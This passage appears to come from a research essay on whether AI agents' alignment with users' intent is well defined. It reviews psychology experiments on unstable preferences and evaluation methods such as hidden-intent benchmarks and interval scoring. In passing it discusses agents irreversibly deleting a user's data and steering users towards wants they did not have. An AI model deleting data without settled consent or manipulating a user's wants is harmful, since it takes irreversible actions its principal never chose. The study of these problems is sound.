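Hospitals often give these patients decision aids, such as leaflets, videos or websites, that explain the options and help people think about what matters to them. Researchers who test these aids often count how many patients are still undecided afterwards. But some of those patients are undecided only because they don't know the facts yet. A patient who makes up her mind as soon as she learns that survival is about the same may have known all along what she cared about. To find out how many patients are torn, we would need to count those who understood the options and still couldn't choose.

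Part of what patients want from the same surgery is completely settled, because no patient wants the surgeon to operate on the wrong breast. That mistake is like deleting the raw data, and the choice between the two operations is like the choice about the drafts. Surgeons don't have to predict which operation an undecided patient will come to prefer, because they ordinarily need her consent before doing either.

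### What we would need to count

The defender is probably right that settled wants cover outright disasters, but probably wrong about many important choices between acceptable options. How much this matters for AI agents depends on which kind of decision people give them. The incidents mostly come from developers' own tests, in which agents were writing software, doing research or taking evaluations. In such tasks, the people in charge usually want a result and want the agent to stay within some limits. The hard choices mostly arise in parts of life that people have not usually handed over to software.

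Being torn about a decision can be a reason to delegate it, as when someone exhausted by comparing care homes for a parent tells an assistant to pick one. People can also hand over a decision without noticing, as Mara did. So agents may face decisions people are torn about, though rarely if people mostly make those decisions themselves.

A study could test the defender's claim by sampling decisions instead of failures. Researchers could collect real tasks that people give to agents and have someone other than the user mark every point where a bad choice could seriously harm her, whether or not the agent went wrong there. Before the agent acted, the researchers would give the user the relevant facts about each point and ask which options she would rule out, which she wanted, and whether she was undecided. They would ask again a few days later.

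The high-stakes reply would be well supported if nearly all users ruled out the same options both times, and those included every option that could be disastrous for them. It would be much weaker if, say, one point in five was like Mara's drafts, where the user might come to want the thing she might also come to regret most. The researchers would need to include points that users hadn't thought of, such as the raw data, since those are easy to leave out and probably the most favourable to the defender. They would also need a wide range of tasks. A study of software projects alone might find that users had settled almost everything important, but we couldn't assume the same of people arranging a parent's care.

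## Do answers report a want or produce one?

Psychologists have evidence that people sometimes work out what they want only when someone asks, and that the form of the question affects what they settle on. Yet a researcher who asks users which options they would rule out, and asks again a few days later, treats the answers as reports of wants the users already had. An agent does the same when it asks Mara about her drafts and acts on what she says.

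If Mara's "delete them" reports a want she already had, the agent has found the target that Christiano's definition refers to, and any other fair question would have found the same one. The value-of-information calculation then applies unchanged. If the question produced the want, the agent helped to make the target, and a different question might have made a different one. Leading questions are bad in both cases, because they give the agent poor information about Mara in the first and change what she wants in the second. The second is the steering problem raised in the triviality objection.

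### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Some of the best-known evidence comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 students pairs of bets with roughly equal expected value. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play and, about an hour later, gave the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

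Someone with a single ranking of the bets should put the higher price on the one she chose. But 127 of the 173 students put the higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. Careless mistakes don't explain this, because they should have gone in both directions. Students chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher in 42.5 per cent of cases, and chose the long shot but priced the safer bet higher in only 3.1 per cent. Indifference doesn't explain it either, since students whose prices contradicted their choices had said they preferred their chosen bet just as strongly as those who were consistent.

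Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price bets and choose between them in different ways. When pricing a bet, they start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough to allow for the odds. When choosing, they have no such starting point and give the odds more weight. One student said looking at the odds for one task and the points for the other gave him "two different perspectives on the problem".

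The first experiment used imaginary bets, so Lichtenstein and Slovic ran another with 14 students who played for money. The students went through every decision three times and heard their earlier answers before giving a final one. Eleven of them still reversed a preference at least once. In a later study, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, they found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

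An interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic shows how stable such answers can be. A student chose the safer bet over the long shot all three times, yet he priced the safer bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. If we had asked him only to choose, we would have concluded that he had a settled preference for the safer bet, while his prices alone would have led us to conclude that he preferred the long shot. So getting the same answer from Mara three times is weaker evidence of a settled preference than it seems, unless the agent has also asked in a different way.

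Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to talk the 11 students out of their reversals. They described a "money pump" to those who held out. With the prices in the transcript, the experimenter could sell the student the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safer bet he preferred, and buy that back for 400. The student would be 150 points poorer and have no bet, and the experimenter could start again. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused to change.

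The nine who changed their answers may be evidence that people have a real preference and can recognise when they have misreported it. But the interviewers became more directive with students who resisted, so the interviews may have produced some of the new answers.

### Prices from a social security number

The two questions in the gambling experiments were both about the bets, whereas Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested whether an irrelevant number could influence what people say they would pay. They showed 55 MBA students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then gave the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, so the students had a reason to take both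 seriously.

Students whose digits were in the top fifth would pay an average of $55.64 for the keyboard, compared with $16.09 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. They agreed on which was better without a firm idea of what either was worth to them. Ariely and colleagues call this "coherent arbitrariness". If we had seen only the consistent ranking, we would have assumed that stable preferences lay behind the prices.

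A student might not know what keyboards cost, so in a second experiment Ariely and colleagues used an unpleasant sound that had no market price. The 132 participants listened to it for 30 seconds before saying how much they would need to be paid to hear it again. Those first asked about a payment of 10 cents wanted about 40 cents on average, and those first asked about 50 cents wanted about 60, even though both groups knew what the sound was like. A later paper by the same researchers, *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, argues that people sometimes can't say whether an experience they have sampled is good or bad until something else suggests an answer.

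Other researchers have had trouble repeating the first result. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, had 316 people roll a ten-sided die twice to generate a price in euros, so that everyone could see it was random. They asked each person whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, and then asked for the lowest price they would accept. People who rolled high numbers asked for €6.07 on average and people who rolled low numbers €5.79, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

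Two reviews interpret this evidence differently. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies and found a correlation of 0.27 between the number people saw and the value they gave, or 0.21 when the number was random. The effect is real, but a correlation of 0.21 means the random number accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Ioannidis and colleagues found no effect in the few studies that used obviously random numbers. The reviews differ partly because Li and colleagues count social security digits as random, whereas Ioannidis and colleagues doubt that participants see them that way. In an earlier study, about a third of participants thought the digits were informative.

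For Mara's agent, the more relevant studies are those in which the number seemed informative. Ioannidis and colleagues found that such numbers do change people's valuations, especially of unfamiliar goods. If the agent says "I'd suggest deleting these", Mara will probably assume that it has read the drafts and has a reason.

### Reasons for a choice they didn't make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) gives a reason to doubt that an agent could check Mara's answer by asking her to explain it. The researchers showed people pairs of photographs of faces, asked which face they found more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. On some trials, the researchers used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

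According to UCF Pressbooks' *Thinking and Intelligence*, the 120 participants noticed only 13 per cent of the switches straight away, and afterwards expressed some suspicion about roughly another 10 per cent. In the remaining cases, they explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down. The researchers call this *choice blindness*. Hall et al. (2010) also found it when they switched the tastes and smells of consumer goods. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the options were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks* reports that some people still accept a switched outcome after the experimenters have told them to look out for false ones.

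Some participants may have noticed the swap but been too polite to say so, or may not have cared which face they got. Results about photographs of strangers also may not carry over to decisions about two years of one's own work. The experiments are better evidence about how people explain their choices than about what they want. People can fluently explain a choice they never made, so a fluent explanation from Mara wouldn't show that she had decided anything before the agent asked.

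Because of choice blindness, the way an agent describes what happened also matters. Suppose Mara replies "sure, probably" to the agent's suggestion, and its final message begins, "As you asked, I deleted the old drafts." She might accept that description and even defend the decision to her colleague. If so, she would have one of the induced intents that Ram and colleagues warned about.

### Whether choosing changes what people like

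If answers can produce wants, people might come to like an option more because they chose it. For decades, psychologists thought they had shown this with experiments in which participants rate a set of items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating typically rises and the rejected item's rating falls.

But the result would also appear if choosing had no effect. Suppose Mara likes archiving the drafts at 6.5 out of 10 and leaving them at 5.5, but her ratings are a little imprecise and she gives both a 6. When we ask her to choose, she picks archiving because she likes it more. She then rates them again and gives 6.5 and 5.5. The gap between her ratings has grown by a full point, which looks like an effect of choosing, but her choice reflected a preference she already had and her first ratings didn't show.

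As Johansson et al. (2013) recount, Chen argued in 2008 that all versions of the design have this kind of flaw, and Chen and Risen later demonstrated it in an experiment with paintings. Researchers can check for it by having people rate everything twice before they choose. If the gap still grows from the first rating to the second, the choice can't have caused it.

The criticism shows that the old experiments can't separate the two explanations, but it leaves open which one is right. In a review of later research, Kanwal and Tran say that choices do change preferences, most often when the preferences were already weak or uncertain. That would include Mara's view of her drafts, though probably not her wish to keep the raw data. The original explanation was that people adjust their attitudes to avoid the discomfort of inconsistency. A large replication of a different experiment designed to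 test that theory failed, although Sleegers et al. (2024), in *When replication fails*, say that their result doesn't refute it.

### The view that practice reveals preferences

The economist Charles Plott defended the opposite position, the *discovered preference hypothesis*. He thought people have consistent preferences, but that their answers reflect those preferences only after practice, feedback and some reason to think carefully. On this view, the students with the cordless keyboard gave odd prices because nobody had asked them such a question before.

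Some of the evidence fits the idea that people's wants are settled for familiar things. Random numbers had little effect on the prices people put on wine, which most people have bought, and informative numbers had more effect when people didn't know the goods. The MBA students' rankings of products also stayed stable when the prices they gave changed. If the idea is right, users' wants should be settled for much of what they ask agents to do. Someone who has handed over ten projects probably knows what she wants done with old drafts, and would give the same answer however the agent asked.

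People seem to be swayed less by wording when a choice is familiar than when it is merely important. Kanwal and Tran cite the well-known finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, though the numbers are equivalent. Choosing a treatment is important, but few people have had much practice at it.

It is harder to show that practice reveals something that was already there. Ariely and colleagues also expect people's answers to become stable, but through what they call "imprinting", in which a first decision sets a precedent and people keep later decisions consistent with it. Both accounts therefore predict orderly answers from someone who has answered several times. But if practice reveals existing wants, people who start from different places should end up in the same place, whereas under imprinting each should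 settle near where they started.

Ariely and colleagues found that the effect of the first number didn't fade as participants heard more of the sound, but when Ioannidis and colleagues had their participants trade the wine in small markets, people's valuations moved towards those of the people they traded with. The average distance between a person's valuation and the group's original average fell from €2.06 to €1.64. A different group would have moved their valuations to a different figure, so they may not have been finding their own values through experience. Ioannidis and colleagues point out that the traders may have been copying each other, or sensibly using other people's bids to estimate what the wine cost in a shop.

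### What Mara's "delete them" could be

Ariely and colleagues suggest a middle position, that a shopper usually has a range of acceptable prices rather than a single figure. She might be sure to buy an average wine at less than $5 and to refuse it at more than $30. Her answer reports something about her when the price is outside that range, but almost anything can tip her decision when the price is within it.

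Mara may be like this about the drafts. Suppose she would keep them if working around them took her colleague five minutes, delete them if it took a whole day, and has no view about anything in between. If the agent tells her it will take five minutes, her "keep them" reports a want she already has. If the agent says two hours, the question may settle what she wants. The range where she has no view is like the admissible completions of her request, since either answer within it is compatible with what she already wants. Her answer can therefore report a want on the settled part of a task, while the question can produce one on the unsettled part.

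The agent's wording could affect Mara's answer, as wording did with the bets. If the agent asks, "Would you rather hand over a tidy folder or a complete record?", Mara compares two things she values. If it asks, "How many minutes of your colleague's time is each draft worth?", she has to start from the clutter and adjust for everything else. Even polite and accurate wording may not be neutral, though a researcher would have to test whether the second question makes her more willing to delete the drafts.

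The order of the questions could matter too. Suppose the agent first asks about a draft whose only change is a new title. Mara says to delete it, and she may then delete similar drafts to be consistent. If the agent instead starts with the draft that contains the missing calibration step, her first precedent is to keep a draft. Either way, her decisions look orderly, and a developer who reads the log might think the agent had discovered her policy on drafts.

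Suppose she regrets the deletion a week later. If her answer reported an existing want, she either misdescribed it or has since changed her mind. If the question produced the want, she did want the drafts gone when she answered, and the agent wasn't working against her when it deleted them. We could still criticise the agent for asking a hurried person a question that made an irreversible choice easy.

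Even without settling which reading is right, an agent can easily ask the question a second way before it does anything it can't undo. For example, it could show her one of the drafts and ask whether she would miss it. If the two answers conflict, it should treat the point as unsettled and archive the drafts. Agreement is weaker evidence, because she may remember her first answer and stick to it.

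### How to tell the two apart

None of these experiments on bets, prices and faces involved an AI agent. Zheng and colleagues did study an AI assistant, and found that people who had answered its questions accepted more of its recommendations unchanged. But acceptance can rise because people trust the assistant more, even if their wants stay the same.

A better experiment would start with people who are about to hand real folders to an agent. Researchers would randomly assign them different wordings of a question about their old drafts, such as a neutral one, one that includes a suggestion, and one that states the cost of clutter. Another group would get no question at first. The agent would archive the drafts whatever people said, so nobody would lose anything. A week later, everyone would answer the same neutral question, without a reminder of what they had said, and again a month after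 that.

Because chance decides who gets which wording, the groups should have the same mix of prior preferences. That avoids Chen's problem, in which people's own choices carry information about what they already liked. The possible results would look like this:

| If the first answers... | Groups on the first day | Groups a week later | Individuals a month after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a settled want | Alike | Alike | Repeat their answer |
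| Produce a lasting want | Differ by wording | Still differ by wording | Repeat their answer |
| Come before people discover a want | Differ by wording | Alike | Repeat their answer |
| Express nothing settled | Differ by wording | Alike | Often change their answer |

Suppose 70 per cent of people say "delete" after a suggestion and 40 per cent after a neutral question. If the figures a week later are 68 and 41, the suggestion has had a lasting effect. If they are 52 and 50, it hasn't, and the answers a month later would show whether people had formed their own view or were still guessing. A comparison with the group that got no question on the first day would show whether the neutral question also had an effect.

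A lasting difference might only mean that people remember their answers and want to be consistent. To check this, the researchers could observe what people do when nobody asks. They could make the archived drafts easy to restore, count how many people in each group restore them, and look at how the same people treat old drafts in their next project. If the suggestion changes what people say but not what they do, it probably produced an answer without producing a want.

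## Can alignment be scored when there is no answer key?

Developers need to score agents now, without waiting for experiments like that one. For them, a practical way to ask whether intent alignment is well defined is to ask whether two careful judges would agree when applying the standard to the same agent working for the same user. Agreement wouldn't prove the judges right, because they could share a mistake about the user. But a developer can't use a standard on which careful judges keep disagreeing. Writing the standard down doesn't guarantee agreement. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) cites a study in which different interpreters of the same written principles agreed only 73 per cent of the time.

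Most current tests avoid the problem by inventing a user. The designers decide what she wants, hide it from the agent, and compare the agent's work with it.

### Tests that hide an intent

*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) starts from existing tests in which an agent shops on a simulated website or serves customers of a retailer or an airline. It turns each task into a list of conditions, such as a product's colour and maximum price. The list represents the user's intent, and a program can check whether the agent's result meets the conditions.

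They then make the user communicate badly. A language model rewrites her request with a deliberate fault, for example by leaving out a condition or stating a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues keep the faulty request only if it passes three checks:

1. Two language models that see the request and the true intent identify the same change.
2. The wording contains that change. If the request is supposed to withhold the price limit, the limit must not appear in it.
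3. Carrying out the request literally has the expected effect. Leaving out a condition should let in more products, for example, while irrelevant remarks should make no difference.

The simulated user also has limited patience. Each question uses some of it, a wrong proposal uses more, and when too little remains the agent has to act on what it knows. She can change her mind about something partway through without fully saying so, sometimes because the agent's question touched on it.

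The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents completed according to the user's true intent. All of them used the same underlying model.

| Setting | Agent that never asked | Best agent that asked |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 52.5 | 58.0 |
| Retail service | 49.9 | 71.6 |
| Airline service | 46.6 | 59.5 |

Asking helped most where the agent's actions changed customers' orders or bookings. Zhang and colleagues also count successes separately according to whether the agent had drawn out the whole hidden intent. In the shopping tasks, a plain asking method scored 19.2 per cent for successes where it had and 31.4 per cent for successes where it had not, so it succeeded more often by filling in the missing parts itself.

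Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, used standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages by truck. They gave language models some of a user's goals and a plan she had made under mistaken beliefs about the starting situation, then told them to name all her goals. No model asked a question without being told to. In a second experiment the models did ask questions, and another language model that had the full list of goals answered for the user.

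The questions helped in some cases and hurt in others. On the block-stacking problems, Gemma-4-26B named exactly the right goals 13 per cent of the time without questions and 42 per cent with them. On problems about planetary rovers, Qwen3.5-27B fell from 52 to 37 per cent. After receiving answers, it added goals the user didn't have in 34 per cent of its responses, up from 5 per cent. This may be partly because the simulated user sometimes gave misleading answers.

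The two tests make different assumptions about what a user can get wrong. In the first, software tracks her current intent and decides what she reveals, and a language model only puts it into words. In the second, she can misreport her goals. But in both she always has a definite list of them. Even when a question makes Zhang and colleagues' user reconsider, she moves from one complete list to another that the designers have already checked, so she can't answer, as Mara might, that she hadn't thought about it.

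In the first of the three checks, Zhang and colleagues discard a request if the two language models can't agree on what it changed. That gives them a clean answer key, but it also removes the requests on which careful judges would be most likely to disagree.

Zhang and colleagues also studied real users, in 16,596 sessions from a working agent platform. They found some misalignment in 23.7 per cent of sessions, under a rule that two judges had to agree. But they judged the sessions against intents that the platform had extracted, so each user had a definite intent on record. We can't tell from the figure how many users actually had one in mind.

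### Checking for consistency instead

Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, propose a test that doesn't require anyone to know the right response. A model that understands what users want should respond in the same way to prompts that express the same intent, and differently to prompts that express different ones.

To measure this, they split the variation in a model's responses into three parts: the part due to changes of intent, the part due to changes of wording, and the part that remains when the same prompt is repeated. Suppose we ask an agent to prepare folders for two purposes, a handover and long-term storage, and word each request in two ways. We record the percentage of files it archives:

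| Purpose | First wording | Second wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Storage | 80 | 100 | 90 |

The overall average is 70. Each purpose's average is 20 away from it, which gives a variance of 20² = 400. Each wording is 10 away from the average for its purpose, which adds 10² = 100. If the agent always does the same thing when given the same prompt, there is no other source of variance, so the purpose explains 400/500, or 80 per cent, of the variance and the wording explains 20 per cent.

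Kunievsky and Evans reworded prompts by translating them through a chain of languages and back into English. They tested five models on subjects such as health, finance and travel. Within each family of models, intent usually explained more of the variation in the larger models' responses, but the increases with size were uneven and often modest.

The test can reveal an agent that archives Mara's drafts when she writes "clean up" and deletes them when she writes "tidy up". This is useful to know, and it requires no view about what she wants done with them. But an agent that deletes everyone's drafts, however they word the request, is perfectly consistent. If we swapped the two rows in the table, so that the agent treated every handover as storage and every storage job as a handover, the result would still be 80 per cent. Kunievsky and Evans accept this limit. In their example, a model trained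 only on economic data from 2020 gives the same outdated answer about 2023 however someone phrases the question, and they count that as a sign that it has understood the question.

Someone also has to decide which prompts share an intent. That is easy when two prompts ask for the quickest route to an airport terminal, but harder with "clean up the folder" and "make the folder easy for my colleague to use". If Mara had decided about the drafts, both prompts could express the same intent. While she is undecided, the second wording might tip her towards tidiness, so an agent that responds differently to it may be responding to a real difference in what she wants.

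The second condition is more useful when wants are unsettled. We could write three versions of Mara's messages: one where she has decided to delete the drafts, one where she has decided to keep them, and one where she says she can't make up her mind. If an agent deletes the drafts in both the first and third versions, we can tell that it failed to register her indecision, even without an answer key for the third.

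### A score with two ends

We can also keep the answer key but leave some answers blank. Suppose a test contains 100 decisions from jobs like Mara's. Users have settled 60 of them, are indifferent about 25, and are unresolved about 15. The agent gets 54 of the 60 settled decisions right, and it passes all 25 that users are indifferent about because it makes a reasonable choice each time.

That makes 79 passes and 15 decisions without a verdict. The agent scores 79 per cent if we count all 15 as failures and 94 per cent if we count them all as passes. In *interval scoring*, we report this range and add that the agent was right on 79 of the 85 decisions with a verdict, or about 93 per cent.

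An ordinary answer key has an entry for every decision, so an annotator would fill in the 15 blanks with what she would have wanted. The agent would score 88 if it happened to match her on 9 of them, but 83 if a different annotator filled them in and it matched him on 4.

| Treatment of the 15 unresolved decisions | Score (per cent) |
|---|---|
| No verdict | 79 to 94 |
| Left out | 93 |
| First annotator's choices | 88 |
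| Second annotator's choices | 83 |
| Any defensible choice passes | up to 94 |

Neither annotator is wrong about the users, but their keys differ by five points. A developer who saw only one key might spend weeks trying to improve an agent's score by making it match one person's taste in drafts.

The last row follows Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*. They consider questions such as whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American might read it as an affectionate name for a Green Bay Packers fan, while a Dutch person might recognise a wartime slur. They count a response as correct if it is right under at least one reasonable interpretation, and show in a simulation that scoring against a single answer per question understates performance.

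Their rule is right for the order of Mara's subfolders, because she doesn't care about it. But she hasn't decided what she wants done with her drafts, and the rule would still pass an agent that deleted them, since that is a reasonable reading of "clean up".

Guerdan and colleagues also report ranges, but theirs reflect what the evaluator doesn't know. The range is wide if the evaluator knows only how many questions have several right answers, and narrower if the evaluator knows which questions they are. For example, the agent scored 88 against the first annotator's key. Suppose 15 decisions have more than one right answer and her key is sound on the other 85. If we knew only how many such decisions there were, all 12 of the agent's misses could be among them, so its true score could be anywhere from 88 to 100. If we knew which 15 they were, only the 6 misses among them would be in doubt,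 so the range would be 88 to 94. More research would narrow it further, but research can't supply the missing verdict on Mara's drafts until she decides.

Some unresolved decisions do have a verdict, though. Archiving the drafts satisfies Mara whichever way she decides, so an agent that archives them has earned a pass. Suppose the agent chose an option like that on 10 of the 15. Its range shrinks to between 89 and 94. If on one of the other 5 it did something that no user could accept, however she decided, that is a failure, and the range becomes 89 to 93. An agent that took the equivalent of deletion on all 15 would stay at 79 to 94. The interval therefore distinguishes a careful agent from a reckless one, whereas passing any defensible choice would give the reckless one 94. (It still counts every decision equally, so a developer would want to weight the drafts more heavily than a file name.)

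Two agents can also be ranked when their ranges overlap. Suppose a second agent gets 50 of the 60 settled decisions right and passes the 25, so its range is 75 to 90, which overlaps with the first agent's 79 to 94. But suppose both agents made the same choice on 12 of the 15 unresolved decisions. Those 12 will count the same for both, so only 3 decisions can separate them. The first agent is already 4 ahead, so it wins whatever the users decide. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (2026) uses this kind of reasoning where labels are missing. It also cautions that shared answers cancel out when the score is the proportion of correct answers, but can change the ranking under F1, a common measure that balances missed cases against false alarms.

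### Agreeing on what is unresolved

With interval scoring, judges no longer have to agree on what Mara wants done with the drafts, but they must first agree that she hasn't decided.

Raw agreement is a misleading measure of how well they do this. If two judges each picked 15 of the 100 decisions at random and called them unresolved, they would still agree on about 75 decisions. Researchers therefore use measures such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two judges who each marked 15 decisions as unresolved and agreed on 90 of the 100 would have a kappa of about 0.6.

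The most direct evidence should come from Ram and colleagues, whose categories these judges would need. Two of them independently coded the same 50 papers, discussed their differences, coded the papers again, and settled the remaining disagreements by discussion. Their account of the method does not include an agreement rate. They were also classifying designs rather than users.

Other researchers have measured agreement on a related question, whether a request is unclear or incomplete. In *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), two authors judged whether 80 search queries were ambiguous and reached a kappa of 0.875. All four disagreements were about clear queries chosen to be hard. In *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), two annotators judged whether descriptions of research ideas were ready to implement, with a kappa of 0.92 on artificial examples and 0.84 on real ones. For requests from users of open-source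 software, *Towards Better Requirements from the Crowd* (2025) reports 0.61 for ambiguity and 0.64 for incompleteness.

These figures are encouraging, but they concern texts, not what the writers want. Mara's request leaves open what to do about her file names, subfolders and drafts. Two judges could agree perfectly on that and still not know that she has an answer about the file names, doesn't care about the subfolders and is undecided about the drafts.

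Judges seem to agree less when they have to explain a gap or act on it. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), three authors sorted the reasons why people had preferred different responses from a model, such as an underspecified task. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was just under 0.6. In *GAIN* (2026), people decided whether someone in a difficult situation should comply with a rule, deviate from it or pass the matter up. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.11, and the researchers concluded that making an answer key by majority vote would be wrong. The two tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but neither shows that outsiders can reliably spot an unresolved preference.

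Disagreement between judges doesn't show that a point is open either. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 language models and three people classify political texts. The models disagreed with one another most on the texts that also divided the people. They recommend using disagreement between models to find the texts that need human review. That would help find open points in Mara's request, but judges would probably also disagree about her file names, which she has settled, and about the order of her subfolders, which doesn't matter to her.

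So the judges need to hear from the user. Under a test suggested in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026), a speaker who can't say what she wanted when asked directly had no determinate intent when she spoke. In the paper's invented example, a manager asks a colleague to "look into" an account, and the colleague writes a risk analysis. The manager replies that this isn't what was needed but can't say what was, and reformulates the request twice.

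The test would fail the parent who can't define a toddler's "mischief," even though that parent has settled what they want. It might also pass Mara, who hasn't, if she made up an answer on the spot. Judges could catch some such answers by asking her the question in a different way, as an agent could.

Clear rules of this kind might improve agreement. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one of their tasks to include more explicit rules and guidance for mixed cases, agreement among the three people classifying the texts rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Some of that improvement may not be due to the new instructions, since the three had written the paper themselves and were classifying the same texts for a second time.

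Some disagreement will remain, because a point can be on the borderline between settled and unresolved (the higher-order vagueness discussed earlier). *AcuityBench* (2026), a test about how urgently patients need care, lets raters mark a case as between two levels of urgency and counts that rating as agreeing with either one. Judges of Mara's request could similarly mark a point as "settled or unresolved".

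Nakamura and colleagues, who compute ranges in much the same way for ambiguous texts, advise treating doubtful cases as ambiguous. In our example, suppose one judge finds 15 unresolved decisions, and another finds those and 5 more that the first called settled. The agent got 4 of those 5 right by the first judge's key. Treating all 20 as unresolved widens its range from 79–94 to 75–95. Calling an unresolved decision settled is a worse mistake than the reverse, because it can make the range narrower than the facts allow. If both judges had wrongly called 5 of the 15 settled, and the agent had matched their key on 3 of them, they would have reported a range of 82–92.

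This caution makes a score less informative when many questions are open. In *GrowLoop* (2026), a fixed panel of experts rated chatbot responses and was unanimous on only about half. If half the decisions in a test of agents had no verdict, the range would be 50 points wide, and a developer would learn little from it beyond the agent's record on the other half.
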